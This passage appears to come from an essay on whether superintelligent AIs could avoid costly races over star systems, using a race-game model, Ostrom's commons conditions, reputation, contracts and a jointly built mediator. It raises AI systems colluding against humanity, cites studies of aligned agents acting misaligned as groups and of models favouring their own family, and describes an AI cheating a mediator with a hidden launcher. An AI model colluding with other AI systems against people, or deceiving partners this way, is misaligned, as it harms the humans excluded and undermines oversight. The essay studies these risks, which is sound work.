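Two superintelligences that agreed not to waste the stars could use the same methods to agree to give humanity none of them. Ostrom's conditions also offer outsiders little protection. The first condition is that everyone knows who may use the resource, and a village can manage its pasture well while keeping its neighbours off it.

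Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained to be aligned individually can still act in misaligned ways as a group. AIs' regard for one another could make this worse. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted with more regard for models of their own family than for others. They note that such regard might encourage useful cooperation, but might also make misaligned agents more likely to work together.

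It is hard to stop AIs from conspiring against people without also making it harder for them to call off a race. Preventing them from reading each other's code, for example, would hinder both. The sellers kept colluding even after their private channel was taken away.

### What would work without an enforcer

In most of these experiments, the software enforced the rules by moving the points that a contract required and carrying out the mediator's plan. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) observes that agents in earlier studies either had equal powers or faced institutions that somebody else had imposed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in lasting human commons, other users or accountable officials penalize rule-breakers.

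Superintelligences would also have no outside enforcer. Anyone strong enough to make them all obey would be a singleton, and could decide how to divide the stars without any of these tools.

In a race between two AIs for a star system worth 100, each nets 50 if both travel slowly and 30 if both travel fast. If only one travels fast, it nets 80 and the other gets nothing.

Repetition needs no enforcer, but it needs more races. If each AI would respond to one breach by racing forever after, restraint pays only when

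50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6.

So even AIs that valued future prizes as much as present ones would need at least a 60% chance, after each race, of meeting again over a prize of the same size for the threat to work. If there is only one race, the threat can't deter them because there is no later race in which to carry it out.

Reputation deters cheating only if other parties will deal with the cheat later and have heard what it did. If there were only two superintelligences, there would be no other parties. If there were many, news of cheating would take years to travel between stars. A known cheat might also be able to trade through a copy that nobody recognized, since, as Anthropic notes, an agent can be copied or put to a new use at will. Reputation had weak results in *CoopEval* even without these difficulties.

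A contract can work in a single race, but only if someone can enforce it. If an AI that raced alone had to give 40 to the other, it would keep 40, less than the 50 it would get by travelling slowly. But it would have just won the whole system and could refuse to hand anything over. The AIs could exchange deposits beforehand, as Assadi suggests for treaties, but then either could keep the other's deposit and race anyway. If a third party held both deposits, it would have to be strong enough to stop two superintelligences from taking them.

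Rules that the AIs vote on have a similar gap, because a vote doesn't make anyone comply. Voting can settle which rule everyone expects, and that helped the fishing agents a good deal. But punishing a superintelligence that broke the rule could mean attacking a well-defended star system.

A mediator looks the most promising for a one-time race, because the rivals could jointly build one that launches probes for both. It would send all the probes slowly if both AIs handed over their launches, but if only one did, it would send that AI's probes fast. An AI that stayed out would get at most 30, so it would do better to join and get 50, even if the two never dealt with each other again. This is close to program equilibrium, except that the AIs share one program instead of using two that read each other.

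The AIs would have to build the launcher while they were still close enough to inspect it, and each would have to be sure the other had no other launcher. An AI with a hidden launcher could hand over the rest of its probes, let the mediator send both sides' probes slowly, and take the whole system with one fast probe of its own.
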